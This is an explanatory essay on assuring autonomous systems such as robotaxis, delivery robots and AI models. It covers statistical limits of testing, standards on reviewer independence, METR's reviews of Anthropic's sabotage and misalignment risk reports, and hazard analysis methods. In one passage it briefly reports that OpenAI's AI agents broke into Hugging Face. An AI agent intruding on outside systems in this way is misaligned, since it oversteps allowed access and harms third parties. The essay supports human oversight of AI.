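# Independent expert review and accident investigation as ways of assuring autonomous systems

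## What expert review and accident investigation add to testing

Independent expert review and accident investigation are two ways of finding out whether a self-driving car, a robot, an automated aircraft function or an AI agent is safe enough to use. Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in a city. Before launch, when there is no crash to study, a panel of outside engineers examines the design and asks the developers what the car does if low sun blinds two of its cameras at once, and who notices if it stops on a railway crossing. Eight months after launch, one of the taxis hits a cyclist. Investigators copy the car's logs, compare what the sensors recorded with what the software decided, and work out why the car did not brake.

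The taxi is an *autonomous system*, a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. The definition also covers a warehouse robot or an AI agent that pays a company's invoices. *Assurance* is justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the work that produces that confidence. The use has to be stated because a taxi that is safe enough for dry streets in daylight may not be safe enough for snow. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that developers can make a system more reliable and still be unable to justify a claim that its failures will stay below some bound.

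A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. A taxi that has lost track of the cyclist beside it is a hazard even if the cyclist turns onto another street. If the cyclist swerves just in time to avoid a collision, that is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. An *incident* is an event in which a system caused or contributed to harm or broke a safety rule, and an *accident* is an incident with serious harm. A taxi that runs a red light at an empty junction has had an incident because it broke a safety rule.

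The developer's reasons for thinking the taxi safe belong in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Independent review* is an examination of the system or its safety argument by competent people who did not build the system and do not answer to those who did. The work of a company's internal safety team does not count as independent review, even if the team is very good, because the team answers to the company.

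### Why testing cannot settle rare failures

Driving a robotaxi for long enough and counting its crashes works as a test for common crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million driverless miles by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, a gap too large for luck to plausibly explain.

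Deaths are much rarer, and there the arithmetic turns against testing. Suppose a system gets through n independent trials without a failure, and let p be its true probability of failing in any one trial. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean record would be a freak result. The usual convention is to rule out every p that would make the clean record less than 5% likely, so the largest p left standing solves

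(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This means that with no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If an AI agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a serious error, its developer can claim a serious error rate below 3 in 10,000. Even if that claim is true, a customer who runs a million tasks a day could see almost 300 serious errors a day.

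For cars, each mile can count as a trial and a fatal crash as a failure. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, reports 36,297 fatal crashes over 3,294 billion vehicle miles, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n ≈ 272 million, so a fleet would have to drive that many miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was below the national one.

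Later figures are available for deaths, which slightly outnumber fatal crashes because some crashes kill more than one person. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, down from 1.19 the year before. For the first half of 2026 the estimate is 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). At that rate, demonstrating an autonomous vehicle's safety would take 294 million miles of driving, and the distance grows as human drivers get safer.

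Whether a rate counts crashes or the drivers involved makes a bigger difference. A collision between two cars is one crash in the national total, but each car's owner would report it. NHTSA's 2024 figures imply that roughly 57,000 drivers were in fatal crashes, or about 1.7 per 100 million miles. A fleet compared with that rate needs only about 175 million miles without a fatal crash. Anyone reading a mileage claim in a safety case should check which count it uses.

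*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A test with no deaths requires the fewest miles. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths, which is 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars.

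Fleets have since grown much larger, and Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the 272 million the formula requires if there are no failures. According to an Arizona news report, *Data* (2026), a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car struck them. Counting that death as one failure raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7 and the requirement to about 430 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to isolate fatal crashes in its statistics. Waymo counts them within a wider class, "serious injury or worse", where its rate is 95% below its human benchmark.

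That is strong evidence that the cars are better than human drivers at avoiding serious injury on the streets where they run, but it arrived after the decision to launch. Kalra and Paddock asked whether test-driving could demonstrate safety before the public rode in the cars, and for deaths it still cannot. Waymo treats the crash data as a retrospective check and says it judges readiness by its safety case.

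The formula also depends on assumptions, and a growing fleet violates most of them. One is that the software stays the same. Waymo added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, according to Clubic. At that pace, the company would have to leave one version unchanged for about sixteen months to accumulate 272 million miles on it.

The trials must also take place in conditions that represent those the system will face later. Waymo (2026) wrote of an earlier update that its operating environment had "changed substantially" since the previous analysis, with airport trips and a larger area around San Francisco. The published comparison leaves out freeways. Finally, the trials must be independent, but thousands of cars running the same program can all make the same mistake on the same day. Miles already driven still provide some evidence about new software on new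 roads, but someone has to judge how much, because the formula does not determine it.

### Judgement beforehand, detail afterwards

Expert reviewers can reason about a failure before it happens, because they can work from how the system is built and where it will run. In May 2026 Waymo stopped driving on freeways in Phoenix and other cities, saying that it needed to fix how its cars handled construction sites. Federal data showed no Waymo incident in Phoenix connected with freeway construction, according to *Data*, so a crash count would have given no reason to stop. Waymo made the decision itself, with no outside panel, but it is the kind of decision a good panel tries to bring about.

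Testing parts separately also misses some failures. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish component failures from what they call system failures, in which parts that all work as required interact in a way that nobody anticipated. Their examples include the loss of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 crashes that involved MCAS, an automated flight-control function. They trace many such failures to engineers who defined "the system" too narrowly, as the machine and its immediate users, and left out the wider organisation and public. Independent reviewers and investigators are probably better placed to question that definition because they did not choose it.

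An expert panel cannot establish how often a failure will occur. Engineers may all agree that glare could blind two cameras at once, yet their estimates of how often it will happen may differ by a factor of a thousand. They can also spend a week on a hazard that never occurs and miss one that does.

Accident investigators study events that have already happened, so there is no dispute about whether those events are possible. A single crash is almost useless as a statistic, but it can reveal more about how the system behaves than a million miles without incident. One well-documented case is also enough to refute a safety case's claim that a system always behaves a certain way, which no amount of driving could have proved. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a requirement that a driverless car give way to emergency services, and cites news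 coverage of a 2023 San Francisco crash involving the robotaxi company Cruise as a sign that this does not always happen.

Crash statistics record the motorcyclist's death only as one fatal crash. They leave out whether the taxi was braking, how hard, and why. An investigator has to get those details from the logs to judge whether the death reveals anything about the taxi.

An accident investigation explains one failure in depth, but the next failure may be quite different. Near misses help because they are more common than accidents and can be studied before anyone is hurt. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest near-miss detection as an early warning for systems where society could not tolerate even one failure.

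Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, fitted both activities into a wider scheme in 2016. Shneiderman (2016), in *The dangers of faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms requires independent oversight*, opened with a recent driverless-car crash and called for oversight from outside. His talk the following year, Shneiderman (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability*, lays out three forms of it:

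- Planning oversight comes before a system goes into use. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?*, he compared it to a zoning board that reviews the plans of a house before anyone builds it.
- Continuous monitoring covers the system while it operates. His model is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.
- Retrospective analysis follows a disaster. Here the model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents and publishes its findings with recommendations. He later floated a similar board for algorithms, an idea that Maryland Today's *UMD Human-Computer Interaction Expert Says Faulty Machine Learning Algorithms Risk Safety* summarises.

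Expert review as described here is mostly the first form, and accident investigation is the third. Monitoring connects them by bringing near misses to investigators' attention, and it can show reviewers that an assumption they accepted before launch no longer holds.

### What learned components change

McDermid and colleagues mention an established driverless system, London's Docklands Light Railway, where physical barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls every train. A car on a public road has no such protection, and its designers can only partly specify its goals. A person asked to drive from York to London makes thousands of small decisions without instruction, and a driverless car has to make those decisions itself.

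*Learned components*, parts whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote, now do much of that filling-in. For example, engineers train a pedestrian detector on many pictures, and it then has to recognise people it has never seen. Because nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like, reviewers have no full written specification to check the behaviour against. If the detector misses someone, investigators may have no faulty line of code to find.

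For critical systems, classical safety engineering typically aims for less than one failure in a billion demands, as Bloomfield and Rushby note. By the rule of three, testing that claim would take three billion demands without a failure. Engineers therefore rely heavily on detailed knowledge of how the system works to support the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that level of understanding infeasible at present for learned components.

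They propose trusting the learned part as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards that engineers can assure by conventional means. The main difficulty, they say, is that a guard that stops a car from hitting other cars has to locate them, which usually takes another learned component. McDermid and colleagues put more effort into the learned part, with a separate safety argument that covers its requirements, training data and development. One vehicle can use both approaches. A reviewer needs to establish how much of the safety case would no longer hold if the learned part turned out worse than its developers believe.

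Findings from a review or investigation can become outdated when the system is updated. Retraining a learned component can change its behaviour in situations that the developers did not intend to affect, so a review of one version supports conclusions about the next only to the extent that someone has shown what changed. By the time investigators report on a crash, the version involved may no longer be running anywhere.

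An expert panel's list of hazards will have gaps when a system operates in open-ended surroundings, however careful the panel's members are. They can list every signal on a closed railway, but not everything that might appear on a street or on a web page that an AI agent opens.

### Why safety investigators leave blame to others

After a fatal crash, several inquiries may run at once. Police investigate whether anyone committed a crime, insurers and courts work out who should pay, and safety investigators try to prevent future crashes. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which sets the international rules for investigating air accidents, makes prevention the sole objective of a safety investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works on the same principle. Under US law, litigants cannot use the board's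 accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages, although they can use factual material that its staff collect.

One reason is that an engineer who expects her statements to be used at a trial will speak to a lawyer first and to the investigator much later, if at all. In the meantime, the rest of the fleet keeps running the software she could explain.

The other reason is that safety investigators look beyond liability. A court deciding liability can stop once it has established who breached a duty. In the motorcyclist's case, that might be the rider who hit the taxi from behind, or the driver who struck the rider and left. A safety investigator would go on to ask whether the taxi slows down in ways that people behind it do not expect. This matters most in the system failures that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, where every part met its requirements, because a great deal may need fixing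 even if nobody is to blame.

Separating investigation from blame can upset bereaved families, who want someone to answer for a death, and a report that blames no one can seem to excuse the company. But the separation gives nobody immunity, because the police and the courts continue their own work. Shneiderman, who wants public NTSB-style reports, also wants more liability. In the interview with Science Friday, he objected to the "hold harmless" terms by which software suppliers escape responsibility for failures. A country can have both no-blame investigations and legal liability, as long as different people handle each and engineers know, before an investigator interviews them, which of their statements a court could later see.

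## Setting up an independent review

The person who commissions a review settles much of what it can find before any reviewer starts work. That person may sit on the developer's board, work for a customer or an insurer, or run transport for a city that is deciding whether to admit driverless taxis. They first choose which decision the review will inform. The question "Is the taxi safe?" is too broad to guide reviewers, but they can work out which hazards matter and what evidence to ask for if the question is "May the company carry passengers without a safety driver in these six districts from March, and on what conditions?"

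The commissioner should also decide in advance what happens if the assessment is negative. Philip Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a US standard for the safety of autonomous products. In *Independence and Safety*, he asks whether a negative assessment blocks the release, produces a list of compulsory repairs, or becomes advice that managers regularly ignore, and whether anyone writes it down. If a company cannot launch without a positive assessment, he argues, managers chasing a deadline will put their effort into passing it. But a veto also makes a lenient assessor more valuable to the company, so it matters more who picks the assessor.

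Most systems need at least two rounds of review. One takes place while the design is still easy to change, because a week before launch the design will be fixed and the launch date announced. The other examines the version that will operate, since it may differ from the early design.

Updates to a system can make even a prompt review out of date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covers the models that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had on 15 July. By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had finished training two more, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The terms of a review should name the events that reopen it, such as a retrained component, a new city, or a near miss of a kind the reviewers had thought unlikely.

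### What makes a reviewer independent

IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software and systems, divides independence into technical, managerial and financial.

Technical independence means that the reviewers did not build the system and that they form their own understanding of the problem. If they test the taxi's pedestrian detector only with the developer's simulator, their tests will repeat any mistake in how that simulator draws pedestrians. Managerial independence means the reviewers choose what to examine and report to someone outside the development team. Financial independence means the development team cannot cut the reviewers' budget, which matters most just after the reviewers have found a problem that is expensive to fix.

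Koopman calls a review independent if the reviewers are competent and have no substantive incentive to reach a particular answer. As a counterexample, Koopman describes an assessor with no managerial or financial independence. She works for the head of engineering, who will get a large bonus if the launch is on time and has promised to fire her and ruin her reputation if she refuses to sign. Good intentions are a weak defence against such pressure. The conflict can also be subtler, as when an assessor's stock options will be worthless if the company misses its deadline.

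That definition includes competence because engineers can easily reassure a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to question them. Koopman gives the example of a review board with plenty of operational experience but only a shallow grasp of machine learning. One person rarely knows everything a robotaxi review needs, so the commissioner should first list the subjects, including at least machine learning, software safety and road vehicle safety, and then check that somebody on the panel covers each one.

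### How much independence the standards require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, and several industries have standards derived from it. Engineers using it give each safety function a *safety integrity level* from 1 to 4, based on how rarely it must fail. Higher levels require the assessor to be more independent of the people who did the work.

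| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures, for a function in continuous use | Minimum independence of the assessor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours | A separate person |
| 2 | Fewer than 1 in 1 million hours | A separate person, or a separate department if the system is novel or complex |
| 3 | Fewer than 1 in 10 million hours | A separate department, or a separate organisation if the system is novel or complex |
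| 4 | Fewer than 1 in 100 million hours | A separate organisation |

For early work such as hazard analysis, the standard has a similar scale based on the worst likely consequence, from a minor injury to very many deaths.

At levels 2 and 3, the choice depends on the developers' experience with similar designs, how complex the system is, and how new the design and technology are. Nearly all of these factors count against a self-driving car with large learned components, so its developer would struggle to justify the weaker option. IEC 61508 also lets a large company use its own staff as the "separate organisation" if their management and resources are separate from the project's. Such a review can satisfy the standard at level 4 without being independent as defined earlier, because everyone involved answers to the same chief executive.

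The car industry's ISO 26262 has a comparable scale, from review by a different person to review by someone outside the department. Koopman thinks these levels are a start but assume a traditional carmaker whose senior managers behave well. A start-up that needs a launch to get its next round of funding puts the same pressure on every department.

UL 4600 deals with more of these pressures. According to Koopman's summary, assessors must disclose potential conflicts of interest and the basis for their claim to competence. They must have had no part in the engineering, and their management chain must be sufficiently separate from the design team's. For life-critical systems, an outside body must also accredit their independence. A firm may therefore help a developer prepare for an assessment or carry out the assessment, but it loses its independence if it does both, which catches out many consultancies.

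### The main forms of review

Independent verification and validation is the most detailed form of independent review. A second engineering team works alongside the developers, often for years, checking that the software meets its specification (verification) and that the specification describes what users need (validation). NASA funds such a programme largely from an agency-wide safety budget, so a project manager who runs short of money cannot easily cancel it. The team can find faults in code that no committee would read. However, this kind of review is expensive, and a team that spends years on one project may come to share the developers' assumptions.

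Railway and defence projects often appoint an independent safety assessor, a person or small firm who audits the developer's safety work and judges whether the safety case is sound. The assessor reads a sample of the documents and watches some of the tests, which costs far less than redoing the engineering. However, the assessor depends on the developer's records and may want the next contract. An independent adviser had supported the flawed safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft before one of the aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006.

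Standing committees retain knowledge from past reviews for longer than temporary panels do. Congress made the US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards a statutory body in 1957. Its members, up to fifteen in number, review applications to build and run nuclear power reactors. Their reports go on the public record, so the regulator can reject the committee's advice but cannot easily hide it. A statute does not protect a committee completely, however. In May 2025 an executive order directed the regulator to cut the committee's work to the legal minimum.

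NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was set up in 1968, after a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the crew of Apollo 1. It too can only advise. All its members resigned in September 2003, after investigators of the Columbia disaster and members of Congress had questioned how much influence the panel had. Congress later required it to report every year to lawmakers as well as to NASA's head, which gave it an audience outside NASA.

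A one-off panel is useful when a standing body lacks the people to answer a question. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator assembled experts from NASA and nine foreign authorities in April 2019 to examine how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. The panel reported that October. But once such a panel disbands, its members aren't responsible for checking whether anyone acted on its advice.

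Company advisory boards are usually the weakest form of independent review, because the company picks the members, sets the agenda and decides what they see. Koopman suggests asking whether the board has an absolute veto over a release until it agrees its concerns have been dealt with. A board without that power may still give useful advice, but he doubts it can replace an independent assessment.

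For the driverless taxis, a city could sensibly hire an assessor to review the safety case and convene a short-term panel to look for hazards that the safety case leaves out. A national regulator that expects dozens of applications has more reason to set up a standing committee.

### Access and redaction in METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. In these reports Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, so they serve much the same purpose as a safety case. The review conditions changed from one review to the next, so comparing the reviews helps show how much each condition matters.

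The first report was a pilot on sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own initiative that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other material, and both organizations revised their documents during the review. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but not with every argument for it. It also acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

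In March 2026 METR reviewed the sabotage report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again saw the unredacted text, though Anthropic withheld five passages from the public version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers both the redactions and the argument. METR found the evidence generally clear and asked for more analysis in places. Because Anthropic revised its report, METR (2026) published reviews of both the February and March versions and listed the differences. Other reviewers could do the same so that readers can see what changed.

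The most critical review came in May, on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and earlier METR research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much research could speed up before AI automated all of it.

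Anthropic had not asked for comment on specific redactions that time, but its report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and the survey itself. Such reliance can make a report impossible for outsiders to check even if nothing in it is redacted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR had seen some of the evidence through other work and had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

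Anthropic's August 2026 report led to two further reviews under very different conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto all of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. That is a good outcome, but a right of veto weakens even a favourable review, because the public sees only the reviews the company allowed.

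The other review involved the most access of any in the series. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training, internal forecasts, and the private version of the August report.

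METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a public benchmark index had climbed 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

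Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

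Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drove the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and risk showing others how to go faster. The second reason is serious because publication could add to the risk under review. But outsiders cannot tell which lines Anthropic removed for safety and which for business.

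The private material changed what the public learned. In August, Anthropic told readers that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI-driven research, which a reviewer with only the public report could hardly have found.

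### New terms, and who pays

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced an arrangement separate from the reviews just described. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed.

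The evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. The design could matter because it affects how much of a model's reasoning takes place in text that people can read. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks to rivals that the evaluators may also work for, but generally aims to share design details when the stakes justify it.

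Anthropic plans three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. How much weight to give Anthropic's decision to let in an outside evaluator therefore depends partly on the evaluator's tier.

Developers and evaluators bargain hard over the terms of a review. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. A contract seen by reporters barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential"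 covers anything the company has not already published, such a clause gives the developer something close to a veto over what evaluators publish.

METR accepts no payment for its reviews and relies on donations, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that it takes free access and usage credits from AI companies. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in pledges over six months of 2026, so losing one company's goodwill would not bankrupt it, but it would lose the access its work depends on.

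Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and expects each firm to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in AI's good reputation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need independence and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Even without equity, an evaluator has more difficulty showing that it is independent when the company it evaluates is also its client.

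Until pooled funding exists, whoever commissions a review can reduce the developer's influence over it by paying the full fee in advance into an account the developer does not control. The fee should not depend on the verdict, and someone other than the developer should choose the reviewers.

### Whether staff can speak freely

A company's documents contain only what it decided to write down. Reviewers often learn where the weak points are from engineers who argued against a decision and were overruled, and those engineers will speak only if they believe it is safe.

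At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at the software platform Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he was given no further details, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The three wrote in an open letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with outside auditors, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*.

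OpenAI rejects that account. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that an internal investigation found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It added that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations and that it was finalising contracts with more assessors.

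The public evidence does not settle who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing an assigned job. OpenAI had an ordinary reason for saying little, since employers seldom discuss dismissals in detail. But its staff cannot tell from the public statements which disclosure OpenAI objected to, and a cautious engineer will therefore tell reviewers less.

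A commissioner can prevent much of this with a written rule that the developer signs before the first interview. The rule should list the few subjects that staff may not discuss, name a person who can settle doubtful cases within a day, and state that an honest answer to a reviewer is not a breach of confidence. Interviews should be private. METR asked AI developers for private interviews in October, and Anthropic now encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague. AI companies and evaluators are also discussing a measure that would have company employees observe the evaluators at work. It would undo most of the benefit if it extended to interviews.

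### Closeness and distance

METR's work at Anthropic is a strong argument for having reviewers work closely with the company they review. Its researchers revised their view of the possible bottlenecks several times as they received more detailed information, so a shorter visit would have led them to a different conclusion. But reviewers who share an office with a company's staff for months also come to like them and to see problems as the company does.

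Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR. Even examiners with legal powers can become too lenient. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, studied the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision before the financial crisis and found its staff too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

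Reviewers can have close access to a developer without depending on it, which removes much of the conflict between knowledge and impartiality. They learn by seeing the logs, meeting the engineers and staying long enough to understand both. They lose impartiality mainly when the developer controls their fees, their next contract or their right to publish. Whoever commissions the review can therefore give reviewers nearly everything an employee sees without giving the developer those controls.

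Friendships between reviewers and the developer's staff are harder to prevent by contract. Rotating the reviewers helps, but each new group has to be trained. A second group that has never worked on the developer's premises can also challenge the draft findings, if it can see the unredacted evidence. Anthropic's terms make this difficult, because even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees. This restriction protects trade secrets, but it also excludes the colleagues best placed to notice that the team has become too close to the company.

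### A checklist for terms of reference

- State the decision, who will make it and by what date, and exactly which version and use of the system the review covers.
- Say what a negative finding does: block the release, require named repairs, or only advise.
- List the expertise the panel needs and who covers each subject. Have every member declare past work, shareholdings and hopes of future contracts.
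- Name someone outside the development team to appoint the reviewers and receive their report. Fix the fee in advance, whatever the verdict.
- Specify access to documents, logs, test tools, the system itself and staff, and record every refusal.
- Guarantee private interviews and protect employees who answer honestly.
- Give the reviewers the final word on their conclusions. Limit redactions to categories agreed beforehand, and let the reviewers disclose how far each redaction weakens what readers can check.
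- Set a publication date that the developer cannot postpone on its own.
- List the changes and events that reopen the review, and name the person who must report them.

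## Finding hazards before the system operates

Once a panel has its terms of reference, it has to look for failures that nobody has seen yet. Suppose a company wants to run delivery robots in a new town. Each robot is a knee-high box on wheels that carries groceries along pavements and crosses roads by itself. When its software cannot identify what is ahead, the robot stops and calls a remote operator. Five outside reviewers have three weeks to find out how the robots could hurt someone.

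Reviewers should start by working alone. Each gets the same description of the robot, its routes and its past near misses, and hands in a list of hazards before hearing anyone else's, so that the discussion cannot change it. In a meeting, the first speaker tends to set the subject. If a well-known braking specialist opens with worn brakes, the group spends the next half hour on brakes, and a junior reviewer who was worried about wheelchair users may decide not to raise the concern. This is one form of groupthink, the tendency of a group to agree too early because its members would rather not disagree.

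People also produce more ideas when they work alone. In a 1958 experiment at Yale, groups of four who brainstormed together produced little more than half as many different ideas as four people who worked separately and pooled their lists. Dallat, Salmon and Goode, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, compared people's risk assessments with one by experts. Individuals did poorly, but their pooled results were significantly closer to the expert analysis. Some of the participants' "false alarms", risks that the experts had not listed, also looked credible to specialists. Whoever merges the lists should therefore keep items that only one reviewer wrote down, and should remove the names so that the group discusses the hazard rather than the person who listed it.

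### HAZOP

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) helps a team find hazards they might miss if they listed them from memory. Engineers at the British company ICI developed the method for chemical plants in the 1960s. The team writes down what each function of the system should do, then combines it with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early" and "late". Each combination describes a deviation from what the designers intended, and the team asks whether it could happen and what would follow.

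Here are three guide words applied to three of the robot's functions.

| Function | No | Late | More |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect approaching vehicles | A parked lorry hides a car from the sensors | At dusk, the software takes two seconds longer to recognise a cyclist | The software reports vehicles that are not there, and the robot stops in the lane |
| Start crossing | The robot stays at the kerb and blocks a wheelchair user | It sets off just before the lights change | It pulls away so fast that it hits a pedestrian in front |
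| Keep moving to the far kerb | The battery dies halfway | The robot slows behind pedestrians and is still in the road when the traffic starts | It rolls past the kerb into people who are waiting |

For every deviation that seems possible, the team records causes, consequences, existing safeguards and any action needed. In the case of the cyclist at dusk, the cause might be that the developers trained the detector on few pictures of cyclists in poor light. The existing safeguard is that the robot waits for an eight-second gap in traffic. That may be long enough to absorb the delay in recognising the cyclist, but nobody has measured the delay. So the team asks the developer's sensing engineers to measure recognition times at dusk, and names the person who will report back.

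HAZOP is slow. The full standard list has eleven guide words, so a system with twenty functions has 220 combinations, which take more than eighteen hours at five minutes each. A tired team starts to accept deviations without examining them properly. HAZOP also focuses on departures from the design, so the team can easily miss cases where the robot does exactly what its designers intended and someone still gets hurt.

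### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts by identifying the harm to be prevented. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, treat safety as a control problem. In their view, accidents happen when the people and software that should keep a system within safe limits give the wrong command or none. One of their examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs unfolded during the descent and briefly triggered their touchdown sensors, as engineers knew they would. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, stresses that every component performed exactly as designed.

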